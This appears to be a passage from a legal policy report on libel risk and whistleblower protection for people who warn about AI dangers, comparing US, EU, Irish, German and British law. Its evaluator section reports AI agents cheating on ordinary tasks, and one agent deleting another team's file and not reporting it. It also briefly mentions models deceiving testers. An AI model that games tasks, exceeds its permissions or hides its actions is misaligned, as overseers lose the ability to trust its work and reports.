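| Protection for public disclosure | Not recommended in the United States | Proposed, on conditions |

In a short list of additional provisions, the guide recommends that legislators "Extend immunity from criminal or civil liability with respect to protected disclosures," without explanation or draft wording. The guide would not protect public disclosures, such as blog posts, so the immunity would cover only reports to officials and managers. Most of those reports already have some privilege against libel claims, but the immunity would still help a whistleblower whose employer sued over one for breach of contract or confidence.

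Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes public after she has reported the problem and nobody has acted within a reasonable time. They would also protect a worker who reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or that an official report would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The rule would not cover classified information. They argue that the present bill forces people either to use official channels that may not work or to lose all protection.

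Both papers call legal protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States, and Ganz and Koch give this as their reason for not recommending it. But it is unprecedented only for most private employees, so Congress would be extending an existing idea to AI companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act can already protect government employees who disclose information to the public. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions during a hijacking alert. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the act could protect his disclosure because no statute had specifically prohibited it.

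The amendments would come closer than any current American law or bill to covering a libel threat. They would protect some public disclosures and forbid an employer to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected activity. Their examples are confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, but the wording is broad enough to include a lawyer's letter about a protected blog post. They would also cover people outside the company who have access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including many evaluators.

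Without immunity, though, the company could still bring the libel suit, and the worker would have to answer it by claiming retaliation. The amendments would presume retaliation if the employer acted within 90 days of the disclosure. A company could avoid that presumption by waiting, because California, New York and Illinois allow a year to sue for libel.

The proposed penalties might deter companies more effectively. An organisation that retaliated could have to pay up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which is up to $50 million for a developer with revenue of $5 billion. Most libel suits against individuals could recover far less. The risk of such a penalty could also discourage a company from suing over an accusation it knows to be false, since its lawyers could not be certain that a court would find the suit reasonable.

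## European and British whistleblower law: does it cover defamation?

European Union law already contains the immunity that the American AI laws and bills leave out, but British law has no equivalent. Under *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, people who report or disclose a breach in the permitted way "shall not incur liability of any kind". Article 21(7) applies this to lawsuits and lists defamation first. It also lists copyright, secrecy and trade-secret claims, so a company would gain little by suing over leaked documents instead of libel.

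### Who qualifies for immunity

The directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including employees, freelancers, board members, trainees, job applicants and contractors' staff, even after the work has ended. The breach can be at another organisation they dealt with through work, so the directive can cover an evaluator's employee who tests a developer's model under contract. The evaluator, as her employer, can also share some of the protection.

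A whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds, at the time of disclosure, to believe that her information was true and within the directive's scope. That scope covers known or reasonably suspected breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy. It also covers acts that defeat a rule's purpose without breaking its letter, and attempts to conceal a breach.

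This standard is easier to meet than the English defence of truth, because an honest and reasonable mistake does not remove protection. The American actual-malice rule goes further, since it can protect a critic who was merely careless.

The whistleblower must also have had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If she adds a false story about her manager's private life, ordinary libel law applies to that part.

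Reports to an employer or a public authority qualify directly. A public disclosure qualifies under Article 15 only if one of these conditions is met:

- she reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months
- she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage
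- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with the company

In their online guide to the directive, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative suggest that an unanswered internal report can be enough to justify going public. Article 15 is stricter, because its first condition always requires a report to an authority.

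Article 15 also leaves room for national rules that protect people who speak directly to the press. In Sweden, for example, the responsible editor, not the source, is generally liable for a libel in a newspaper.

### A failed safety test in the newspaper

Suppose an engineer in a frontier developer's Berlin office learns that the company released a model that had failed a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. She tells a newspaper, and the company sues her for libel in Germany.

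She first has to identify a breach of EU law, and a failed test is not automatically one. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing the model without fixing the problem could breach the Act. The company might answer that it added a filter after the test, or that its internal standard was stricter than the law. She only has to show that her belief was reasonable, even if the company turns out to be right. The test report and a manager's message approving the release without changes would probably be enough, but a rumour from a colleague probably would not.

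Her protection then depends on what she did before she spoke to the newspaper.

| Before telling the newspaper, she... | Would Article 15 protect her? |
|---|---|
| told only her manager, who ignored her | Only if she can show a danger to the public or good reason to avoid the authorities |
| told an authority, which took no action for three months | Probably |
| told an authority, which investigated promptly and found no breach | Doubtful, since the authority may have acted appropriately |
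| told nobody, because the public was already using the model | Possibly, if she had good grounds to fear imminent or irreversible harm |
| told nobody, because she thought the authority was understaffed | Doubtful |

The last row describes a realistic worry. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. But Article 15's examples are collusion and hidden evidence, and a judge might not treat a small staff as comparable.

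If she qualifies, she can rely on her disclosure to ask the court to dismiss the libel case, but the directive does not specify how early the judge must decide, and it does not pause the rest of the case. If the judge applies the immunity only at the end, she would avoid damages but still bear the cost of her defence, which was nearly all of the deterrent in the earlier model. The EU's anti-SLAPP directive could allow earlier dismissal, but mainly in cross-border cases.

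Other provisions also discourage the company from suing. Countries must penalise anyone who brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower. Under Article 24, no contract can waive the directive's protections, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from making a qualifying disclosure. The company could still sue the newspaper, which would have to rely on ordinary libel defences.

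If the engineer's accusation was wrong because she misread the test report for understandable reasons, the immunity would prevent the company and any executive she named from recovering damages from her, however much business or reputation they lost. The directive does require penalties and compensation when someone knowingly discloses false information. The company can also publish a factual rebuttal, since the directive defines retaliation as causing "unjustified detriment".

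No prominent ruling appears to have applied Article 21(7) to a libel suit, though lower-court decisions across 27 countries are hard to trace. It remains unclear how much evidence a whistleblower needs to claim immunity and whether a judge should consider that claim before the other issues.

### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

Before August 2026, an AI whistleblower had to connect her concern to an area the EU Whistleblower Directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

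Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. In July the European Union had postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not change Article 87. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The postponement still narrows what people can report, because companies cannot breach duties that do not yet apply. It does not affect the Berlin engineer, because the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

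National whistleblower laws have their own lists of reportable breaches, so legislatures also had to update those lists. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) did so just in time for Germany, adding breaches of the AI Act from 29 July. In a country that has not updated its list, a whistleblower can argue that Article 87 applies anyway, because the AI Act is a regulation and binds national courts directly.

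The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language from people with a professional connection to a developer. They can stay anonymous while they send documents and answer questions through a secure inbox. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

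The tool can help someone who fears a libel suit because a company cannot easily sue a person it cannot identify, and because the inbox gives her a dated record that she went to an authority before the press. The directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities. But a report to the AI Office may not start the three-month period in Article 15, because that article refers to the directive's chapter on national channels. Koivula and Koch expected reporting to a national authority to give the strongest protection, so a cautious whistleblower might report to both a national authority and the AI Office.

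But the tool makes it harder to justify going straight to a newspaper. The company will ask why the engineer feared retaliation if she could have told the AI Office anonymously.

### Where the protection runs out

**Risks that break no law.** A model might show worrying signs of deceiving its testers while its developer complies with every rule. The directive would not cover a warning about this unless the developer's conduct defeated the purpose of those rules. Koivula and Koch also think it unclear whether the directive covers risks from models used only inside a company. That is a serious gap, because companies may use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. Ganz and Koch likewise criticise American laws that protect only reports of violations, because legislation has not caught up with AI's risks.

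Human rights law may help whistleblowers who are sued for defamation. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist clients' tax documents, and the Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that the fine violated his freedom of expression, even though the documents did not reveal illegal conduct. The case concerned a criminal conviction, so it does not settle how a court should treat a libel claim.

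**Staff outside the EU.** According to Koivula and Koch, the directive covers someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract, or abroad under a contract governed by EU law. An engineer who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract fits neither description. Even if she reported a breach of the AI Act to EU authorities, a Californian judge hearing a libel case against her would not apply Article 21(7).

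Outside researchers who test a public chatbot have a customer relationship with its developer, which is unlikely to count as work-related. They can use a separate AI Act complaints tool, but not anonymously, according to the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka. Complaining through that tool does not give them the directive's immunity. Advocacy groups also lack that immunity, because the directive defines a whistleblower as a natural person.

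The directive takes effect through national laws, and not all countries have implemented it faithfully. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five countries for missing the deadline; Germany's fine was €34 million. Koivula and Koch note that every member state had a law by July 2025, but that a Commission review had found faults in several of these laws.

Ireland, where several developers have their European subsidiaries, treats defamation as an exception. Section 14 of the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014) bars civil claims over a protected disclosure "other than a defamation action". For defamation, the Act gives only qualified privilege, which a whistleblower loses by acting with malice. The directive's preamble treats a whistleblower's motives as irrelevant, so an Irish engineer who had good grounds for her warning but also wanted revenge might lose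 a case she should win under the directive. Irish legislators kept the exception when they revised the Act in 2022 to apply the directive.

Ireland is tougher on abusive claimants. A company that brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower commits a crime and can be fined up to €250,000. Directors who consented to the suit can go to prison for up to two years. Knowingly making a false report is also a crime. Neither rule solves the engineer's main problem, because a libel claim can be weak or mistaken without being vexatious.

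German law gives whistleblowers general immunity for passing on information, without mentioning defamation. But they must pay for harm caused by a false disclosure if they made it through gross negligence, whereas the EU directive requires compensation only if they knew the information was false.

### Britain: a remedy for dismissal, not for libel

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers in England, Wales and Scotland. A worker whose employer dismisses or mistreats her over a protected disclosure can claim compensation from an employment tribunal, with no upper limit on lost earnings. The Act also voids any part of an agreement that would stop her from making such a disclosure, but it does not make her immune from a libel claim.

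The British Act is broader than the directive in one respect. It covers information that the worker reasonably believes tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. A London engineer could therefore report a dangerous model that complied with every regulation.

A whistleblower who tells a newspaper qualifies for protection only if she reasonably believes that her allegation is substantially true and does not act for personal gain. She must usually have told her employer or an official recipient first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The Act relaxes these conditions for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

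An engineer who met all of these conditions could win her tribunal claim and still lose a libel case in the High Court. If she were sued over a report to her manager or a regulator, she would rely on qualified privilege. If she were sued over the newspaper story, she would have to prove that her statements were true or use the public-interest defence. The evidence that showed the tribunal her belief was reasonable would help with the public-interest defence, but she would have to pay for two sets of proceedings.

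| Law | A libel claim over a qualifying disclosure | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | No liability | Covered only if the conduct defeats a rule's purpose |
| Ireland | Qualified privilege, lost through malice | Covered if they threaten health or safety |
| Germany | No liability, except for grossly negligent or deliberate falsehoods | Generally not covered |
| Britain | Ordinary libel defences | Covered if they threaten health or safety |

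She could argue that the libel suit was itself retaliation, since British courts let former workers claim for mistreatment after they leave. But a tribunal cannot stop a High Court case, and the company would reply that it sued to correct a falsehood. The Court of Appeal accepted a similar explanation in *Jesudason v. Alder Hey* (2020), where a surgeon had made serious allegations about his hospital and the hospital wrote letters to others rejecting them. The court held that the letters harmed him, but that the hospital wrote them to set the record straight, not because he had blown the whistle. That reasoning protects employers who answer accusations they believe to be false, and would also help a developer that sued.

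The Employment Rights Act 2025 extended whistleblower protection to reports of sexual harassment but did not add immunity from libel. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has long campaigned for an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and support whistleblowers. Such an office could help the engineer find a lawyer, but it would not by itself give her a defence to a libel claim. Sir John Whittingdale's anti-SLAPP bill would help her more if Parliament passes it, because it would cover her disclosure to the newspaper whether or not she counted as a whistleblower. She would still have to show that the company was abusing the courts.

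## Who remains exposed, and the proposals to protect them

British law can compensate a whistleblower for losing her job and still leave her to defend a libel suit. Similar gaps exist almost everywhere. A critic's exposure depends mostly on whom she tells, what she has signed and where the company sues. In the table below, each of five speakers has good grounds for what she says, and a developer sues her for libel in a local court. Wyoming represents the ten American states without an anti-SLAPP law, and Germany represents the European Union.

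| Speaker | California | Wyoming | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who reports to a regulator | Absolute privilege, except for knowingly or recklessly false reports of a crime to law enforcement | Probably privileged, but no special motion to end the case early | Generally immune if she reports a breach of a law on the whistleblower act's list |
| Former employee who posts online | No privilege, but an early motion with legal fees; claims under her old contract are harder to stop | Ordinary libel defences only | Immune only if she told an authority first or had an accepted reason not to |
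| Evaluator with access under contract | Early motion if the results are public and are not advertising; contract claims are harder to stop | Ordinary libel defences; contract claims also possible | Staff may be immune if they reveal a breach, which a test score rarely does |
| Independent researcher who publishes test results | Early motion; claims over terms of service partly unsettled | Ordinary libel defences only | No whistleblower immunity |
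| Nonprofit running a critical campaign | Early motion, but little help against subpoenas | Ordinary libel defences only | No whistleblower immunity |

The employee is the safest of the five in all three places, but if the regulator does nothing, the public never hears her warning. Whistleblower law gives the researcher and the nonprofit almost no protection.

German libel defences are also weaker than American ones. In Germany, a speaker often has to prove that a damaging factual claim is true. However, courts strongly protect opinion, and companies usually seek an order against repeating the claim rather than large damages. The EU's anti-SLAPP directive could help in a cross-border case, but by July 2026 Germany had not reported a complete law implementing it.

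Wyoming lawmakers are sponsoring an anti-SLAPP bill after similar bills died two years in a row (Shimizu Harris, *Lawmakers sponsor bill to bar lawsuits intended to silence free speech*, 2026). North Dakota's legislature could consider one in January 2027 (News From The States, *Free speech protection bill headed to North Dakota Legislature next year*, 2026).

### An evaluator that ranks named models

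The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how an evaluator might be exposed. One of its tests measures how often 20 named AI models cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. No developer is publicly known to have threatened Gray Swan over the tracker, and the dispute considered here is hypothetical.

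A developer with a poor score could claim that the score was false and drove customers away. A percentage is a factual claim, so a court can test it. "Cheated" is partly a judgement, and the evaluator could defend it as an opinion based on disclosed facts. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is sensible but leaves readers less able to judge for themselves whether the agents cheated.

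American law gives testers leeway in their choice of words. *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments from a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room", although its engineer had heard the sound move along the wall. The Supreme Court held in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) that this inaccuracy did not prove actual malice, but the ruling came 14 years after the review.

Gray Swan also invites people to report errors and keeps a public log of changes. If an evaluator repeats a score after learning that it is wrong, the developer has the evidence it needs to show actual malice. Correcting mistakes promptly makes that accusation hard to support.

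An evaluator that tests unreleased models under contract faces risks besides defamation claims. If the contract requires the developer's approval before publication, publishing without it is a breach even if every score is correct. The developer can also decline to invite the evaluator back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing current results. The example in the paper is an invented evaluator, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. But the incentive is plausible, and libel reform would not remove it.

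### A federal anti-SLAPP law

In late 2024 Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Jamie Raskin and Kevin Kiley introduced the *Free Speech Protection Act*, which would have created a special motion to dismiss SLAPPs in federal court. The motion would have paused discovery and created a presumption that a losing claimant pays the speaker's legal fees, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Bipartisan bill would protect speech from harassing lawsuits*. EFF noted that judges would generally have had to rule within 90 days.

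The bill did not advance. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *We need a federal anti-SLAPP law* asks people to support it or a similar bill "the next time it is introduced", which suggests that no general bill is pending. But ModernAction, a website that helps people write to their legislators, describes an unnamed bill with the same 90-day limit, so someone may have reintroduced it.

A brief search found only one current bill, the *End Foreign Abuse of United States Courts Act* (2026), S.3983, which is much narrower. Introduced in the Senate on 4 March, it covers suits by governments and entities of foreign adversaries, and of other countries with a pattern of frivolous suits against Americans. It might cover a suit by a Chinese developer against an American critic, but not one by OpenAI or Google. Like the AI whistleblower bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it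 first.

A general federal anti-SLAPP law would help all five speakers if the company sued them in federal court. Stern compares Jessica Kivell, whom Entergy sued in federal court in Arkansas, with a defendant in a California state court, and argues that only the California defendant had real recourse. A federal law would also settle whether federal judges may hear motions under state anti-SLAPP laws, because Congress can set procedures for federal courts. It would need little public money, though judges would have to hear more motions.

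The proposed federal law might not protect a blogger in Wyoming. A company could sue her in a Wyoming state court, and defendants generally cannot move an ordinary libel case from a court in their own state to federal court. An earlier bill, the SPEAK FREE Act of 2015, would have let them do so. Without a similar provision, companies could avoid the federal law by suing in state court.

Opponents can fairly object that the law would make claimants produce evidence early even in states whose legislators have rejected that rule. Supporters also have reason to check the exemptions, because the bill that ModernAction describes would leave out many workplace and whistleblower claims. That exemption is sensible if it only protects workers' own claims against employers, but if it also covers an employer's suit over a non-disparagement agreement, it would exclude former employees when they most need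 help.

### Immunity, and the engineer whom a whistleblower names

An immunity clause in an AI whistleblower law would mainly help employees who report to officials or managers. Former employees who post their concerns online would benefit only if the law also protected public disclosure. The clause would cost taxpayers almost nothing, but people wrongly accused by a whistleblower could lose their right to damages.

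Suppose a whistleblower wrongly says that a named engineer deleted a failed test result. The engineer may lose his job and struggle to find another in a small field. Unlike his employer, he has no press office to reply for him. Blanket immunity would leave him without a remedy even if the whistleblower had made the story up.

The usual answer is to limit immunity to people who reasonably believed what they said. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would have held in the same circumstances. A senior evaluator who skipped an obvious check could therefore lose protection that an office assistant would keep. The table applies this condition to four versions of the false accusation, assuming that the accusation was public and that the engineer is a private person in a state where he has to prove only negligence.

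| Basis for the accusation | Could he win damages now? | Could he win if the law gave immunity for reasonable belief? |
|---|---|---|
| She invented it | Yes | Yes |
| She repeated a rumour without checking | Probably | Probably |
| She misread a log that most experts would have misread | Probably not | No |
| She had good evidence, but wanted revenge | Probably not | No |

The reasonable-belief condition would deny protection to invented and careless accusations. Ganz and Koch would protect disclosures regardless of motive, so a spiteful disclosure that met the condition would still be protected. Spite does not weaken good evidence, and a motive test would encourage companies to search a whistleblower's messages for signs of anger.

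The two right-hand columns are almost identical because a person who reasonably believes an accusation is not negligent in making it. In the United States, the engineer would therefore lose little from the immunity. The whistleblower might also gain little, at least against a libel claim, because a large developer already has to prove actual malice, which is harder than showing that the whistleblower's belief was unreasonable. If the clause made her prove that her belief was reasonable, she might do better to rely on ordinary libel law instead.

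The immunity would be more useful against claims for breach of contract or confidence. It would also help if a judge had to decide early whether it applied and the claimant had to pay the defendant's legal fees when it did. A provision that only grants immunity would require neither, and judges often leave factual questions such as reasonableness until after discovery.

An engineer who is falsely accused by honest mistake still deserves a way to clear his name. In 1988 a group convened by the Annenberg Washington Program, a communications policy institute, proposed letting either side in a libel dispute choose a trial that would decide only whether the statement was true. There would be no damages, and the loser would pay the legal fees. The proposal never became law. A version for whistleblower cases, without the fee rule, could give the engineer a public finding that the accusation was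 false without ruining an honest accuser. Legislators could also copy the EU directive's requirement that each part of a disclosure be necessary, so that an accuser could name the engineer only if the warning made no sense without his name.

### A privilege modelled on harassment complaints

California already has a privilege that offers compensation as well as immunity. Section 47.1 of its Civil Code, in force since 2024, protects statements that people make without malice about sexual assault, harassment or discrimination they experienced. It does not limit the audience, so it can cover a public post. The speaker must have had a reasonable basis for filing a complaint, whether or not they filed one. A speaker who defeats a defamation suit over a protected statement can recover their legal fees and three times the harm the suit caused them.

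An AI version could protect statements about a serious danger from an AI system. It would help the former employee most, since no American law now gives her a privilege for a blog post. It could also help the independent researcher, but a nonprofit would benefit only if legislators extended it to organisations as well as individuals.

Section 47.1 makes sense partly because the speaker was present at the events she describes. AI warnings are often second-hand, so legislators might limit the new privilege to tests the speaker ran, documents she read and events she saw. The privilege would then not cover an advocacy group that repeated an insider's account.

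A version of California's privilege for people who raise AI safety concerns would also need to define "malice" carefully. Under California's law, the word can mean either hatred or ill will towards the claimant, or a lack of reasonable grounds for believing the statement. Many former employees are angry with the company they left, and the company would say so in court. The reasonable-belief test would be a better condition because it ignores how the speaker feels about the company.

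The triple damages are harder to justify when the claimant is an individual. An engineer falsely accused by a blogger might sue, fail to prove malice, and then owe the blogger money. A fairer law would reserve triple damages for suits by companies.

### Evaluators as "covered persons"

The proposed federal AI whistleblower bill protects employees and contractors of a developer. An evaluator's staff often work for neither the developer nor its contractor, because developers sometimes give access through unpaid partnerships. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect any "covered person", including an organisation, that has access to a non-public system or related safety information under a written agreement. Their proposal would ban retaliation by any entity that can influence the covered person's work through a written contract.

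Suppose an evaluator told a federal agency that a developer had published only its favourable test results, and the developer then cancelled the evaluator's access. Under this proposal, the evaluator could claim retaliation and go straight to federal court if the Labor Department's procedure did not suit the case. Gitau and colleagues point to *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own employees.

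The change would do much less for an evaluator that only publishes a ranking. Most scores do not reveal a violation of law or a substantial danger, and publication would be protected only if the evaluator met the proposal's conditions for going public. The law would still not cover researchers who test public chatbots, because they have no agreement for access to a non-public system.

Developers might respond by giving fewer people access. The proposed presumption that any adverse action within 90 days of a report is retaliation would give them more reason to do so, since even an ordinary decision not to renew a contract could lead to a dispute. This worry is serious while access is voluntary, but it will matter somewhat less as outside scrutiny becomes compulsory. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, although the audit will check whether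 they followed their procedures, not whether their models are safe.

A ban on retaliation also cannot protect the donations an evaluator receives. In 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received no money directly from AI developers, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Those donors can stop giving for any reason. Transluce publishes the figures so that readers can take them into account.

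### Safe harbours and promises not to sue

A legal safe harbour is a commitment, by a company or in law, that people who test a system in good faith will not face legal action for it. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have some protection from company policies and from the US Department of Justice. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that AI safety testers have nothing comparable. In February 2025 it found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

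The legal safe harbour that Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would protect only researchers who followed an AI company's rules for disclosing flaws. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a summary of the proposal, notes that a researcher might have to justify her conduct in court, and that a company that promised not to sue her could still suspend her account. The proposal therefore includes a separate technical safe harbour.

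This would mainly help independent researchers, by protecting them from claims over terms of service, copyright and computer misuse. Developers would have to read reports and distinguish researchers from other users. Someone who persuades a model to explain how to make a nerve agent can claim to be doing research, and the company may have to decide whether to close the account before it knows who the person is. An outside body that vouched for researchers in advance would make that decision easier, though it might favour people at well-known institutions.

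A safe harbour for testing may not cover what a researcher writes about the results. A developer could agree not to sue her over how she tested its model, and still sue her for defamation for calling the model dangerous. To close this gap, the developer could publicly promise not to sue anyone for defamation over a statement about AI risk unless it has evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false. It could also promise to ask for a correction before suing.

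A large developer would give up little by making such a promise in the United States, where it would probably have to prove actual malice anyway. It would give up more in England, which has no such rule. The promise would benefit all five speakers, including the nonprofit, and would not require legislation.

The weakness of such a promise is that the company can withdraw it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement terms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). A developer could make the promise firmer by writing it as a contract that speakers can enforce and that protects anything they published before a withdrawal. The promise should also cover suits that the company pays executives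 to bring, but it could not fairly stop an engineer from suing at their own expense.

### Who pays for the defence

Legal defence funds help speakers regardless of how much protection the law gives them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, runs a fund that helps AI safety whistleblowers pay for lawyers and other legal expenses. The AI Whistleblower Initiative gives AI whistleblowers defence grants and a list of lawyers, some of whom work for free. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask technical experts about a concern without revealing confidential information, according to Gitau and colleagues.

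These funds mainly serve insiders, so an independent researcher or a nonprofit may have to find help elsewhere. Their money also covers much more where courts end weak suits quickly. For example, a fund might promise $50,000 to the former employee from the earlier model, who values speaking at $20,000.

| Her position | Chance of a suit at which she falls silent, without the grant | With a $50,000 grant |
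|---|---|---|
| Full defence costing $300,000 | 6% | 7% |
| Early dismissal costing $60,000, with no fee recovery | 25% | 67% |

A grant of this size hardly changes the first speaker's decision, but it pays most of the second speaker's legal bill. Donors who want to protect critics in Wyoming might therefore achieve more by funding a lobbying campaign for an anti-SLAPP law there than by making a few more grants.

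Defence funds encourage reckless accusations less than critics might expect. A fund that pays only for lawyers leaves a liar to pay any damages, and it can refuse people who have no evidence. Competitors could still use a fund to finance attacks on a rival, as OpenAI suspected Elon Musk of doing. Publishing the names of large donors would make this easier to detect, but it could discourage some of them from giving.

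Media liability insurance can cover both the defence and any damages. It suits evaluators and nonprofits that publish regularly, and some policies are open to individual writers. If the former employee had a policy that left her to pay only the first $25,000 of her defence, then, ignoring the premium, she would speak unless the chance of a suit was above about 44%, or 80% if the policy also covered any damages.

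A speaker has to buy insurance before a legal dispute starts, as The Midas Project found when insurers turned it down after OpenAI's subpoena. Policies commonly exclude statements that the speaker knew were false, which preserves some of the deterrent against lying. Many also exclude breach of contract, so they would not help a former employee whose company sued over a non-disparagement agreement. A pooled scheme for AI critics could cover groups that commercial insurers reject, but it would need many members who rarely get sued, and a field this small might not have enough of them.

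### What a speaker can do before publishing

None of these proposals will protect someone who wants to publish next week, but she can reduce her risk, mostly by doing what careful reporters do. The points below are general and do not replace legal advice.

Suppose a researcher plans to write, "The company faked its biological weapons test." This accuses the company of deliberate fraud, and she would need evidence of what its managers intended. She could instead write, "The company's published report describes four tests. I ran the same four and the model failed two of them. The company did not answer my questions. I think its report gives a misleading picture." The first three sentences state facts she can prove, and the last is an opinion whose basis readers can see. She should also say how many attempts she made and which version of the model she tested, since a true result can mislead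 if she leaves out unsuccessful attempts.

Simply adding "I think" to the original accusation would make it hardly any safer.

A critic should keep her test logs, dated copies of web pages and notes of conversations. Records helped the Dawn Project answer the claim that it had rigged its Tesla tests. But the company may obtain them in discovery, and a message such as "not sure this is true, posting anyway" could be its best evidence of actual malice. If she has doubts, she should resolve them or state them in the post. A court can penalize her for deleting messages once a dispute looks likely.

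Asking the company for comment before publication gives it a chance to correct errors. The request also warns the company, which may respond with a lawyer's letter, and an insider who makes the request may reveal her identity. A reporter or an established nonprofit can usually take these risks more easily than a current employee. Whoever publishes the claim should include any plausible explanation the company gives.

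If she names a junior engineer, the engineer could also sue her, so she should name the engineer only if the warning depends on it. If the matter falls under a regulator, reporting it there first may give her a privilege in California and a route to immunity in the European Union.

A critic should show a lawyer her draft and every agreement she has signed before she shows the draft to the company. For an insider, the contract may be a bigger danger than a libel claim, and sharing a document with a reporter may breach it even before anything is published. A critic's conversations with her lawyer are generally confidential, but her messages to friends about the draft usually are not.
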